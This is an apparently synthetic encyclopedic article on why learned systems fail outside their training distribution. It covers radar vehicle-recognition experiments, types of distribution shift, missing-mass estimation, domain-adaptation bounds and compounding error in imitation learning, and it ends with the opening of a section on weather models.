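# Out-of-distribution failure of learned systems trained on sparse, non-repeating data

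## Sparse, non-repeating data and distribution shift

Out-of-distribution failure is a learned system's loss of accuracy or control in conditions unlike those that produced its training data. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Some of these systems are used in fields where the important events are rare and seldom recur in the same form, such as battles, car crashes, record storms and attacks by an inventive opponent. Records of such events are sparse and non-repeating, which makes failure more likely and harder to foresee.

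Vehicle recognition from radar images is a well-measured case. Synthetic aperture radar images the ground from an aircraft, by day or night and through cloud, and armies want software that identifies the vehicles in those images. Examples are expensive, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute in *ATRNet-STAR* to secrecy, collection costs and the difficulty of labelling. They estimate that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, a 1990s set of images of ten military vehicles, taken mostly at a single grassy site. Networks now score about 99% on it. Liu and colleagues spent nearly two years on a larger set, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

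In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a standard image network on two of those scenes, sandstone and bare soil, with an average of about 490 images per vehicle type. The network correctly identified 96.8% of the vehicles in other images from the same two scenes. It identified only 22.8% when the same vehicle types appeared in a factory area, a town and a wood, where random guessing would get 2.5%.

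The ground around the vehicles was part of the problem. When Shaya blanked out a square over each vehicle and trained the network on what remained, it still scored 75.6% in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9% in the new ones. On MSTAR, it scored 73.3% with only a 16-pixel border of clutter visible. The network had fitted whatever separated the classes in that collection, including the background. But the background can't fully explain the failure, because accuracy in the new scenes rose to only 30.8% when Shaya showed the network just the square containing the vehicle. That square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fills about 45, so some local ground stayed in view, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from changes in the vehicles' own radar echoes.

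### Training, testing and the shared source

A classifier is a learned system that assigns an input to a category, such as "tank" or "no tank". Its developers collect pairs of inputs x and correct labels y, hold some pairs back for a test, and adjust the network until its answers fit the rest. The score on the held-out pairs estimates how often the classifier will be right on new pairs, provided they come from the same source.

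The training distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input x and label y under the conditions that produced the data. The test distribution Q(x, y) gives these probabilities under the conditions of use. Distribution shift is a difference between P and Q. Held-out accuracy estimates accuracy under P, and it carries over to Q only if the two distributions are the same or are related in a known way.

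The support of the training distribution is the set of situations to which it gives nonzero probability. An out-of-distribution input can be inside the support but improbable, like a hailstorm in a year of driving, or outside the support, like a view looking down at 60 degrees when all the training flights were recorded at 15 degrees. More data from the same source will eventually include a hailstorm, but never the 60-degree view.

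Held-out scores can overstate performance even without a distribution shift. Shaya points out that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so a random split puts nearly identical images in both the training and test sets. The standard split of ATRNet-STAR is random, so a high score on it is probably due in part to test images that closely resemble training images.

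A learned controller, or policy, chooses actions: it steers a car or moves a robot's arm. Its outputs therefore affect the inputs it sees next. If a classifier mislabels one photograph, the next photograph in the pile is the same as it would have been. If a controller steers slightly too far left, the next camera frame shows the road from slightly too far left, perhaps a view that the careful driver in the training recordings never produced. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write one step of this loop as a product:

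p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world, o is what the sensors report, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and r is the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. The policy supplies the third factor, so a new policy can reach states that the recordings barely cover even if every other factor stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues don't count this as a distribution shift, because no mechanism has changed, but other researchers do when they study controllers that learn from fixed recordings. A controller's own small mistakes can also lead it into states unlike those in the recordings, a process known as compounding error.

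### Kinds of shift

The usual way to classify distribution shifts is to factor the joint distribution in both ways, P(x, y) = P(y | x)P(x) = P(x | y)P(y), and identify which factor has changed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) derives the three classic kinds of shift this way.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A flexible model that has captured P(y | x) correctly may still do well on the new inputs, according to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), and a more rigid one can improve if its developers give extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the new conditions. Such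 examples have to exist in the training data, and reweighting can't supply them if every image was taken in daytime.

Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, without a change in what each outcome looks like. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives the example of an epidemic, where a classifier trained when few patients had a disease will underestimate the number of sick when many do. Bayes' rule can correct for this. Suppose that 5% of the patients in the training data were sick, and that the classifier gives a new patient a 20% chance of being sick. If 30% of patients are now sick, the odds grow by a factor of (0.30/0.70) ÷ (0.05/0.95), about 8.1, and the same symptoms mean a 67% chance. The correction requires an estimate of the new rate and assumes that the symptoms have not changed. Developers also cause label shift themselves when they add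 extra examples of a rare class to the training set so that the network sees enough of it, which is common with sparse data.

Concept shift is a change in the correct label for a given input. In an example from *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a radiologist might have labelled a certain patchy pattern on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia before 2020, but afterwards the same pattern might be COVID-19. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates concept shift as perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of shift to adapt to, since it changes P(y | x), which is what a classifier estimates. It is also hard to notice because the X-rays look the same as before, so a monitor that checks only the inputs won't detect it.

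Real changes often combine several types of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) cites criticism that covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, is too narrow an assumption for common tasks, and it analyses a type that combines them. The type of shift can also depend on what one takes the input to be. In the radar case, if the input is the whole image, a new scene is a covariate shift, because an image of a truck is still labelled a truck. If the input is the background texture that the network was partly using, the new scene is a concept shift, because the texture that used to go with one vehicle now goes with others. Some assumption about the change is still necessary, because correction is impossible if P and Q may differ in any way, as *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) points out.

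Controllers face another kind of shift, changed dynamics, in which the same action in the same state leads to a different result. A car braking on ice is an everyday example. Wibowo and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a toy world of moving obstacles. If the obstacles always advance one cell per step, the scene keeps changing but there is no shift, because the rule is constant. If they start to jump two cells, the dynamics have changed. Their taxonomy also covers sensors. In one example, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later, the agent starts on the left 30% of the time, but the camera has become mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so monitoring the inputs would not reveal the change until the agent moves.

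A novel tactic is a shift that an opponent chooses, often because the system handles it badly. *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* (2026), published by CEPA, a think tank on European security, reports that Russian crews fit their vehicles with cages, improvised armour and camouflage, and that a recogniser trained on older images may no longer recognise a tank. Whitty (2022), in *The Battle with Data*, recommends that US forces deliberately make similar changes, such as altering the shade of an aircraft's paint or slightly changing its radio signature, so that what an enemy recorded in peacetime doesn't match what arrives in war. Neither article measures the effect, but the reasoning is sound. Unlike in a natural shift such as nightfall, Q here depends on the classifier, because the opponent looks for conditions in which it does worst. Good average performance over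 many conditions therefore offers little protection, as the opponent needs only one in which the classifier fails. The opponent can use any of the earlier kinds of shift. For example, new paint changes the inputs, and using a civilian lorry to carry missiles changes what an old input means.

### Scarcity and non-repetition

When people say a system had too little data, they can mean that it had too few examples of a stable world (scarcity) or that the next case differs in kind from the earlier ones (non-repetition). Wars and disasters often involve both problems, which is probably why people confuse them, but each also occurs without the other.

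*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) studies scarcity on its own. Dangerous moments are often rarer than one in a million in driving data, while standard methods for rebalancing data handle ratios up to about a thousand to one. Training uses samples to estimate the direction in which to adjust the network. Liu and Feng prove that if ordinary driving contributes nothing to the adjustment on average, and the typical size of a sample's contribution doesn't depend on whether it is dangerous, then an estimate from all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of one that ignores the ordinary driving, where p is the probability of a dangerous event. For a one-in-a-million event, that is a factor of a million. They describe this growth as exponential in rarity, which is correct only because they define rarity as −log₁₀ p. As a car gets safer, it also produces fewer failures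 to learn from, and testing its safety on the road would take hundreds of millions of miles. The theorem assumes a fixed distribution, under which collecting more rare cases does solve the problem, though slowly.

Shaya's second experiment kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the distance between training and test viewing angles. Each network trained on 230 images of each of the 40 vehicle types. When these all came from one downward viewing angle, the network scored 83 to 89% on other images from that angle, so 230 images per type were enough for fairly good accuracy there. Averaged over all the angle combinations Shaya tried, accuracy fell to 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the 230 images over two or three angles didn't help, though Shaya did not test whether much more data at every angle would.

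Filling the gap for only some vehicle types made accuracy on the others worse than leaving it empty for all. In one version with a 45-degree gap, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and the other ten had none. Accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle, and the model labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 well-covered types. Shaya interprets this to mean that the model had learned to treat the appearance of the angle as a clue to the class. A user of such a system would see good results at that angle for most vehicles, but usually the wrong name for the rest.

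Non-repetition can also be a problem when data are abundant. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes how models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Training those models on more data from 2019 would not have prevented the failures.

War generally seems to provide too little data, though Ukraine looks like an exception. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the shortage of combat data among the limits of AI systems for military decisions. Probasco and colleagues put the number of recorded uprisings in the hundreds at most, and add that an enemy hides its rarest and most valuable equipment. In Ukraine, one non-profit has gathered 2 million hours of drone video since 2022, according to War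 Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a set of 5 million annotated frames and a detector that finds 70% of enemy targets, but gives no false-alarm rate.

Both descriptions are right because they count different things. Ukraine has millions of examples of what a tank looks like from a drone, but only one example of a war from which to predict the next. The ministry keeps adding new frames, which is sensible when the vehicles keep changing, but frames from this front all come from the same war. Reuse of the data has already begun. In August 2026 Britain secured access to the platform, and the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes a first trial that uses Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic cables to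 guard a British defence site against protesters and spies. The size of the dataset doesn't show whether patterns from a battlefield will carry over to guarding a site in peacetime, because that depends on how the distribution shifts between the two settings.

Some writers consider non-repetition a permanent barrier. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that command in war requires abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling situation to its best explanation. Because machine learning generalises from past cases, they argue, more data or computing power can't close the gap. Their argument is about the kind of logic commanders' decisions require, and it doesn't settle how far a recogniser or a robot can generalise beyond its examples, which can be measured. Some rare events are also less strange than others. Probasco and colleagues contrast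 human conflict with weather, where instruments are plentiful and the same well-understood physical laws govern every storm.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers can prove that a failure is unavoidable, or that an error is bounded, under stated assumptions, but a particular system may not meet them. One such result concerns missing mass, the probability that the next case is of a kind absent from the data. Experiments that withhold rare events, such as by deleting the strongest storms from a weather model's training data, isolate the effect of non-repetition better than anything else, because the experimenter knows exactly which events are missing from the training data. However, the deleted storms still obey the same physics as the rest.

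Perturbation tests change a robot's lighting, camera position or load and record what happens. They can attribute a failure to a particular change, but only if someone thought to test that change. Adversarial tests, in which an opponent tries to make the system fail, can find weaknesses that the testers didn't anticipate. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search doesn't rule one out, because the attacker may have given up too soon.

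Records of systems in use contain real shifts, but several things usually change at once, and the number of uneventful cases is often unknown. Military reports, such as the US Air Force's account of an experimental target recogniser, come closest to the hardest conditions but tend to give few numbers. Trials of remedies compare systems with and without some protection, and their results hold for the shifts tested. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed with the part of the interaction that had shifted, and that no method was best in every case, so a claim that a system is robust means little unless it specifies the shift.

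## What theory says about prediction and control beyond the data

An analyst can estimate the missing mass, which is the chance that the next case is of a new type, from the record alone. The usual method is the Good-Turing estimate, which is the share of recorded cases whose type occurs exactly once. If a record holds 40 engagements and 30 of them are of types seen only once, the estimate is 30/40, or about a 75% chance that the next engagement will be of a new type.

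The estimate works because an engagement removed at random from the record can stand in for the next one to arrive. It would look new if its type appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of 30 of the 40. A type with probability p adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected share of cases whose type appears only once, because the removed case must be of that type and the other n − 1 must not. The sum of these terms over all types is also the expected missing mass of a record with n − 1 cases, so the estimate's average error is just the amount by which one more case changes the expected missing mass. McAllester and Schapire prove in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that this average error is at most 1/n, or 2.5 percentage points for 40 engagements.

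The method comes from wartime codebreaking. Operators of the German navy's Enigma machine picked a three-letter sequence from a book as part of each key, and they tended to reuse sequences, such as an entry at the top of a page where the binding had creased. According to McAllester and Schapire, Alan Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the operators had used the current sequence before.

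A single estimate can still be far off. By McAllester and Schapire's formula, the missing mass is, with 95% confidence, no more than the estimate plus (2√2 + √3)·√(ln(60)/n), where n is the number of engagements. For 40 engagements that margin is 146 percentage points, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the margin to ten points takes about 8,500 engagements. Later researchers have found tighter margins, but 40 engagements is still a small sample under any of these formulas.

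The estimate also depends on how the analyst defines the types. If the only types were "attack" and "defence", both would recur many times and the estimated chance of a new type would be zero. If the types took account of weather, terrain and every weapon present, each engagement would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. A useful set of types groups engagements that a system would handle alike, but the system's developers may not know which those are until it has failed on some of them.

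Even with a good catalogue, the calculation assumes that engagements are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Engagements in a single offensive resemble one another, so a record from one campaign can contain many repeats and make the estimated chance of a new type too low for the next campaign. An opponent can also study past engagements and choose a new type, so the chance of seeing one then depends on the opponent's choice.

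A system doesn't always fail on a new type of input, since the new type may resemble an old one closely enough. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) analyses the harder case, in which a classifier can't label a group of inputs reliably until it has trained on at least one of them. A group seen once in n samples may have a frequency of around 1/n, which makes it worth learning, or it may be so rare that it will never come up again. The classifier can't tell which from one example, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise all the single examples, including those from groups that will never come up again. In Feldman's illustration, there are 50,000 samples from 50,000 groups, and the frequency of each group is proportional to one over its rank. About 17% of the samples are the only ones from their group. The best achievable error is about 15%, and a classifier that doesn't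 fit these single samples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. Techniques that limit memorisation, such as compressing the network, can therefore reduce accuracy most on rare groups.

### Small probabilities and clean test records

When the missing mass is small, it is very hard to estimate. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every possible distribution, however long the record grows. A simple version of their argument compares two worlds in which nearly all cases are of one type. For a record of n cases, the other types have a total probability of 1/n² in one world and 1/(100n²) in the other. If n = 40, these are 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 160,000. In either world, the chance that all 40 cases are of the common type is at least 97%. When that happens, any estimator must give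 the same answer in both worlds, and in one of them it is wrong by a factor of at least ten.

That version lets the distribution change with the length of the record, but the full theorem shows that for any estimator, there is a single fixed distribution on which it keeps missing at ever greater record lengths. The proof only guarantees a relative error above 0.01%, with a probability above 0.01%. Mossel and Ohannessian made no serious effort to improve these constants, so the theorem rules out reliable convergence but leaves open how large the errors are in practice.

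The result is compatible with the Good-Turing estimate's small absolute error. A long enough record can establish that the missing mass is below 1%, but not, without further assumptions, whether it is one in ten thousand or one in a million. That difference can matter a great deal if the unseen case is a disaster. The Good-Turing estimate does achieve a small relative error for heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare types are so numerous that new ones keep turning up. An analyst who knows the distribution's formula can sometimes fit its parameters and calculate the missing mass from them. Mossel and Ohannessian prove a parallel impossibility for the chance that the next measurement will exceed every earlier one, as when a flood breaks the record.

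Testing has a similar limit. Suppose a system passes all 40 of its trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 7.2%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 7.2%. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n. It takes 299 such trials to get the limit below 1%, and about three million to get it below one in a million. To show that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, its makers would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, in line with the hundreds of millions that Liu and Feng cite.

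This arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and take place under the conditions in which the system will be used. Suppose all 40 trials used familiar types of engagement, but 75% of future engagements will be of new types. The trials then bound the failure rate only for the familiar 25%, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.072, or about 77%. Strictly speaking, each change to the software also restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

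### Noisy learning signals

Rare events also make training harder. Each training step follows a gradient averaged over a batch of examples. In Liu and Feng's theorem on the "curse of rarity", ordinary driving contributes zero to that gradient on average, but any one ordinary moment may still shift it strongly, which adds noise without adding information about danger.

To prove this, let Y be one example's contribution to one component of the gradient, μ its average, and p the probability of a dangerous event. The variance of Y is E[Y²] − μ². Setting the contributions of all ordinary examples to zero leaves the average at μ, because they contributed nothing to it. If contributions are typically as large in ordinary moments as in dangerous ones, the variance falls to pE[Y²] − μ², which is at most p times what it was. This gives the factor of a million for a one-in-a-million event.

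With batches of 1,000 examples, only about one training step in a thousand would include such an event. Discarding the ordinary examples removes their noise, but someone still has to collect about a million examples to find one such event. The assumption about equal sizes is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random, as Liu and Feng acknowledge. Once the network handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples should change it less, and the penalty should shrink.

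Dangerous examples are hard to pick out. Mislabelling an object in one video frame may be harmless, but the same mistake over consecutive frames can cause a crash, and such runs of mistakes are much rarer than single ones. A filter also can't select a kind of dangerous event that the recordings don't contain.

### Error bounds for a changed distribution

So far the future has followed the same distribution as the record. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limit how much accuracy a classifier can lose when it doesn't. They call the training conditions the source and the conditions of use the target. For every classifier h in a chosen family,

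target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

Developers measure the source error on held-out data. The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ, based on how often classifiers in this family disagree with each other. Each pair of classifiers has a disagreement rate in the source and one in the target, and ½d is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. A version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

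To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½d, plus λ, the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

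Ben-David and colleagues state the result for two labels, but the same proof works for any number. It therefore applies to Shaya's radar network, which had an error of 3.2% in familiar scenes and 77.2% in new ones, so ½d + λ was at least 74 percentage points. If some network of the same design could recognise the vehicles in all the scenes, λ would be small and nearly all of the gap would come from divergence. A covariate shift can make d large while λ stays small, whereas a concept shift that changes many labels makes λ large. No classifier then does well in both domains, so one trained to do well on the source alone will do badly on the target.

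Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled target images by training a second classifier to tell the two domains apart. The more accurately it does so, the larger the divergence. Estimating λ, however, requires labelled target images. Even a large divergence doesn't prove that a classifier will fail, because the worst pair in the family may be two classifiers that nobody would train.

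No target images exist before a new war or a new kind of accident. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) examines a popular response, training a network on several sources and pushing it towards internal features that look alike across all of them. This reduces the divergences among the sources, but the bound depends on the divergence from the target, which developers can't compute. A revised bound for several sources still contains the distance from the target to the nearest member of a set of distributions built around those sources, such as mixtures of them. Making the domains look alike can also discard useful information, and the paper cites a proof by Johansson and colleagues that this loss increases λ.

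A few labelled examples from the new conditions can help. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a weighted mix, with weight α on errors in the target and 1 − α on errors in the source. The mixed error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). A larger α reduces the harm from a mismatched source but makes the result depend more on chance in the few target examples. The best weight depends on the divergence d and the sizes of both datasets, so source data can be worth keeping even when they are a poor match.

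### Why nothing is certain outside the support

No learner can guarantee success on inputs outside the support of its training distribution. Let A be a set of inputs with zero probability in training and total probability q in use, and suppose there are two possible labels. Two worlds could then be identical except that every input in A has the opposite label. The training data contain nothing from A, so they follow the same distribution in both worlds, and the learner produces the same classifier from the same data. That classifier is wrong about each input in A in exactly one of the two worlds. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least q, so at least one of them is q/2 or more.

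Labelling the inputs in A by coin toss would give an expected error of q/2. With k possible labels, the average error over all labellings of A is q(1 − 1/k), which is again no better than guessing. More data from the same source or a bigger network does not change this, but a learner that can reject inputs can avoid these errors by giving no answer.

Methods that correct for a shift have to assume that this situation does not occur. Reweighting, for example, multiplies the influence of each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so P(x) must be above zero wherever Q(x) is. In slides for a machine learning course, Mohri defines sample bias correction by two other conditions, that the labelling rule is the same in both domains and that the source's support lies inside the target's. Both conditions can hold even when the target includes inputs that the source never produces.

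Yet Shaya's network identified 22.8% of the vehicles in new scenes, about nine times the rate of guessing. The argument includes possible worlds in which parking a truck in a wood turns it into a different vehicle, which doesn't happen in the real world. Extrapolation is possible to the extent that developers can rule out such alternatives.

### Assumptions that permit extrapolation

Suppose a carmaker has tested a car's brakes at speeds of up to 80 km/h, where the braking distance is 32 metres, and wants to predict the distance at 90 km/h.

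Known physics gives the most precise answer. If the tyres' grip is constant, braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car needs 32 × (90/80)², or 40.5 metres. One measurement is therefore enough to determine the whole curve. The prediction fails if the grip changes, as it does on ice.

Smoothness is a weaker assumption. A carmaker who knows no physics, but assumes that each extra km/h adds at most one metre to the stopping distance, can conclude that the car will stop within 42 metres at 90 km/h. At 150 km/h the same reasoning gives a limit of 102 metres, but the physical formula gives 112.5. The assumption fails above 100 km/h, where each extra km/h adds more than a metre, even though it is consistent with all the measurements up to 80 km/h.

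A carmaker can also rely on causal relations that stay the same from place to place, called invariant. Suppose that dark surfaces on the test roads happened to grip well and pale ones badly. A model that predicts braking distance from colour will go wrong in a country where the reverse is true, while one that uses speed and grip can still work, because these determine the distance in both countries. Researchers look for invariant relations by comparing several environments, but sparse data may come from only one. Even a carmaker that knows the causes may not know how braking distance changes with speed above 80 km/h, so it usually needs physics or an assumption of smoothness as well.

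Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, turn smoothness into a guarantee for controllers that face random disturbances, such as gusts of wind. They assume that the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the disturbance. They also assume a limit ρ on the Wasserstein distance between training and use, which is how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. With high probability, the expected loss in use is then at most

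average training loss + Lρ + a sampling term that shrinks with more training runs.

The guarantee covers the average over a set of controllers, from which the user draws one at random. It doesn't require the target to lie inside the training support. If each run has one gust and every gust becomes 2 m/s stronger, then ρ is 2, even if no gust in deployment matches any gust in training. L depends on the controller, so a designer can trade slightly worse training performance for less sensitivity to change. For linear systems, Herceg and Antunes show how to compute this trade-off.

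However, ρ has to be set using information from outside the training data. Because ρ is an average, a 1% chance of a gust 100 units stronger counts the same as a certain increase of one unit. The guarantee therefore limits only the average loss, and the loss in the extreme gust can be far higher. Zhao (2026) similarly warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model that natural shifts don't follow.

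### Compounding error in controllers

The simplest way to train a controller from recordings is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Ross and Bagnell (2010) prove in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total loss from its mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the clone picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε per step, measured in the states the expert visits. Write εₜ for that probability at step t, so that the εₜ add up to Tε. Until its first mistake, the clone visits the same states as the expert, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. From then on it may be in unfamiliar states and pay the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are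 at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε.

With an average error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the bound is 10 expected mistakes. In the worst case, all the risk falls on the first step, where the system has a 10% chance of going wrong and then failing on all 100 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, the same argument gives about 5. A classifier that labels 100 separate images with the same error rate makes 0.1 mistakes on average, so feedback can increase the expected number of mistakes a hundredfold.

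*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from Kääriäinen in which quadratic growth does occur. A system predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it is given the correct previous item, but in use it is given its own previous answer, so one mistake can make every later answer wrong until a second mistake cancels it. For 100 items and an error rate of 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

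The extra cost can grow linearly with T if mistakes are recoverable. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε, which is 0.1 in the example if u = 1 and 0.5 if u = 5. On a cliff road u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. Here ε is the error in the states that the clone itself visits, which the original recordings don't provide. Their DAgger algorithm collects these states by running the clone, asking the expert what to do in each state it reaches, and retraining on all the data gathered so far. This requires an expert available throughout training and a setting where the clone can safely make mistakes.

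Fourteen years later, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can often do just as well. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the clone more the less probability it gives to the expert's action. They assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the family of policies contains the expert's policy, and that the clone uses one policy at every step. The chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run is then at most proportional to log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the family and n is the number of recorded runs. For a given family, this bound doesn't grow with the length of the run, T. Since a departure adds at most T to the cost, the extra cost grows at most linearly with T. Under these conditions, even asking an expert during training can't improve on cloning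 in general without further assumptions about the family of policies.

Errors again grow quadratically if the clone has to learn a separate policy for each step. They can also do so if the expert acts partly at random, unless mistakes are recoverable. The requirement that the clone be able to represent the expert's policy may matter most. In the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), where the controller didn't observe the full state, the clone's errors grew strongly with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks where the clone could represent the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* suggests that a mismatch between clone and expert may be a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of recordings. Such mismatches are likely with human experts, since a network that copies a driver from camera images has no access to what the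 driver heard or remembered.

### Continuous actions

These results suit choices such as "left" or "right", where a clone can match the expert exactly. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a clone whose angle is always within a hundredth of a degree of the expert's may never match it exactly. Its error rate is then 100% by the measure used in the earlier proofs.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially in this setting. In its examples, the expert acts smoothly and predictably, and the effects of any disturbance die away by themselves. The learned policy still does worse than the expert over H steps by at least a constant times 1.05ᴴε, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. Here ε is the error a good algorithm can reach in the expert's own states.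 The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other system, and there are too few recordings to tell which system the learner has. Sending no commands would keep both systems stable but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the two. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, sending no commands produced a smaller error than every learned policy they tried.

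The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics and can't experiment after receiving the recordings. Its policy must be smooth, depend only on the current state, and add no randomness except noise that is the same in every state. If any one of these restrictions on the policy is dropped, the construction no longer works. In the simulations, diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better than ordinary cloning. Committing to four or eight actions at a time, known as action chunking, helped further. If the system may be unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. But ordinary cloning works even then if the expert stabilises the system and the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Skilled operators may provide little of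 that spread because they seldom stray from their usual path.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In its setting, error over H steps can grow as 2ᴴ for a policy that sees only the current state. With chunking, where the policy commits to k actions at a time, error grows by at most about (k + 1)^(H/k) if the policy fits the expert well over all k actions. For 20 steps and k = 5, those factors are about a million and 1,296. A policy that chooses one action at a time but bases it on an older state gets exactly the same reduction, so the benefit seems to come from relying on past states. Chunking and using older states both make a policy react later to surprises, which could be a serious handicap against an opponent.

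Another approach is to round continuous actions to a finite set, which makes exact matches possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies this method. Rounding introduces its own error, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can also compound exponentially, so rounding is safe only when something in the system or the method limits the error's growth.

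All these theorems about cloning assume that the controller operates in the same environment that produced the recordings. Errors can therefore compound even when the environment stays the same, and any change in the dynamics is an additional source of error.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A worst-case theorem proves that at least one bad problem exists, but not how common such problems are. Foster and colleagues trained clones to control a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, and varied the length of the task. With costs scaled for length, the clones' shortfall against the expert did not grow as the task got longer, so exponential growth is not the rule for continuous control. *To Distill or Decide?* did find growth, so a constant shortfall is not the rule either. Upper bounds can be just as far from typical behaviour. For example, the sum in Ben-David and colleagues'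 inequality can exceed 100% for a classifier that works well in its new setting.

Another approach is to average over plausible problems instead of assuming the worst case. Feldman does this by assuming a prior distribution for how common the groups are, and gets definite numbers. But the numbers depend on the prior, and a record of 40 engagements, 30 of them unique, gives little evidence for choosing one. In most fields with sparse data, the practical way to find out how a system behaves beyond its training data is to test it there.

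Worst-case results are a better guide to what an opponent might achieve, because the opponent chooses the conditions. But the opponent still has to find the system's weakness, and the theorems don't show how long that takes.

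## Weather experiments on unseen extremes

Weather is a good test bed for systems that must work beyond their training data, because researchers can compare their results with a long record and with physics-based forecasts. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere from observations and a physics-based model, usually for the years since 1979. Extremes are rare in ERA5, but new ones keep occurring as the climate warms. Numerical weather prediction solves the equations of atmospheric motion, which still apply when temperatures exceed the previous record. If a numerical model forecasts a record heatwave that a learned model misses, the heatwave was predictable, so chaos in the atmosphere doesn't explain the learned model's failure.

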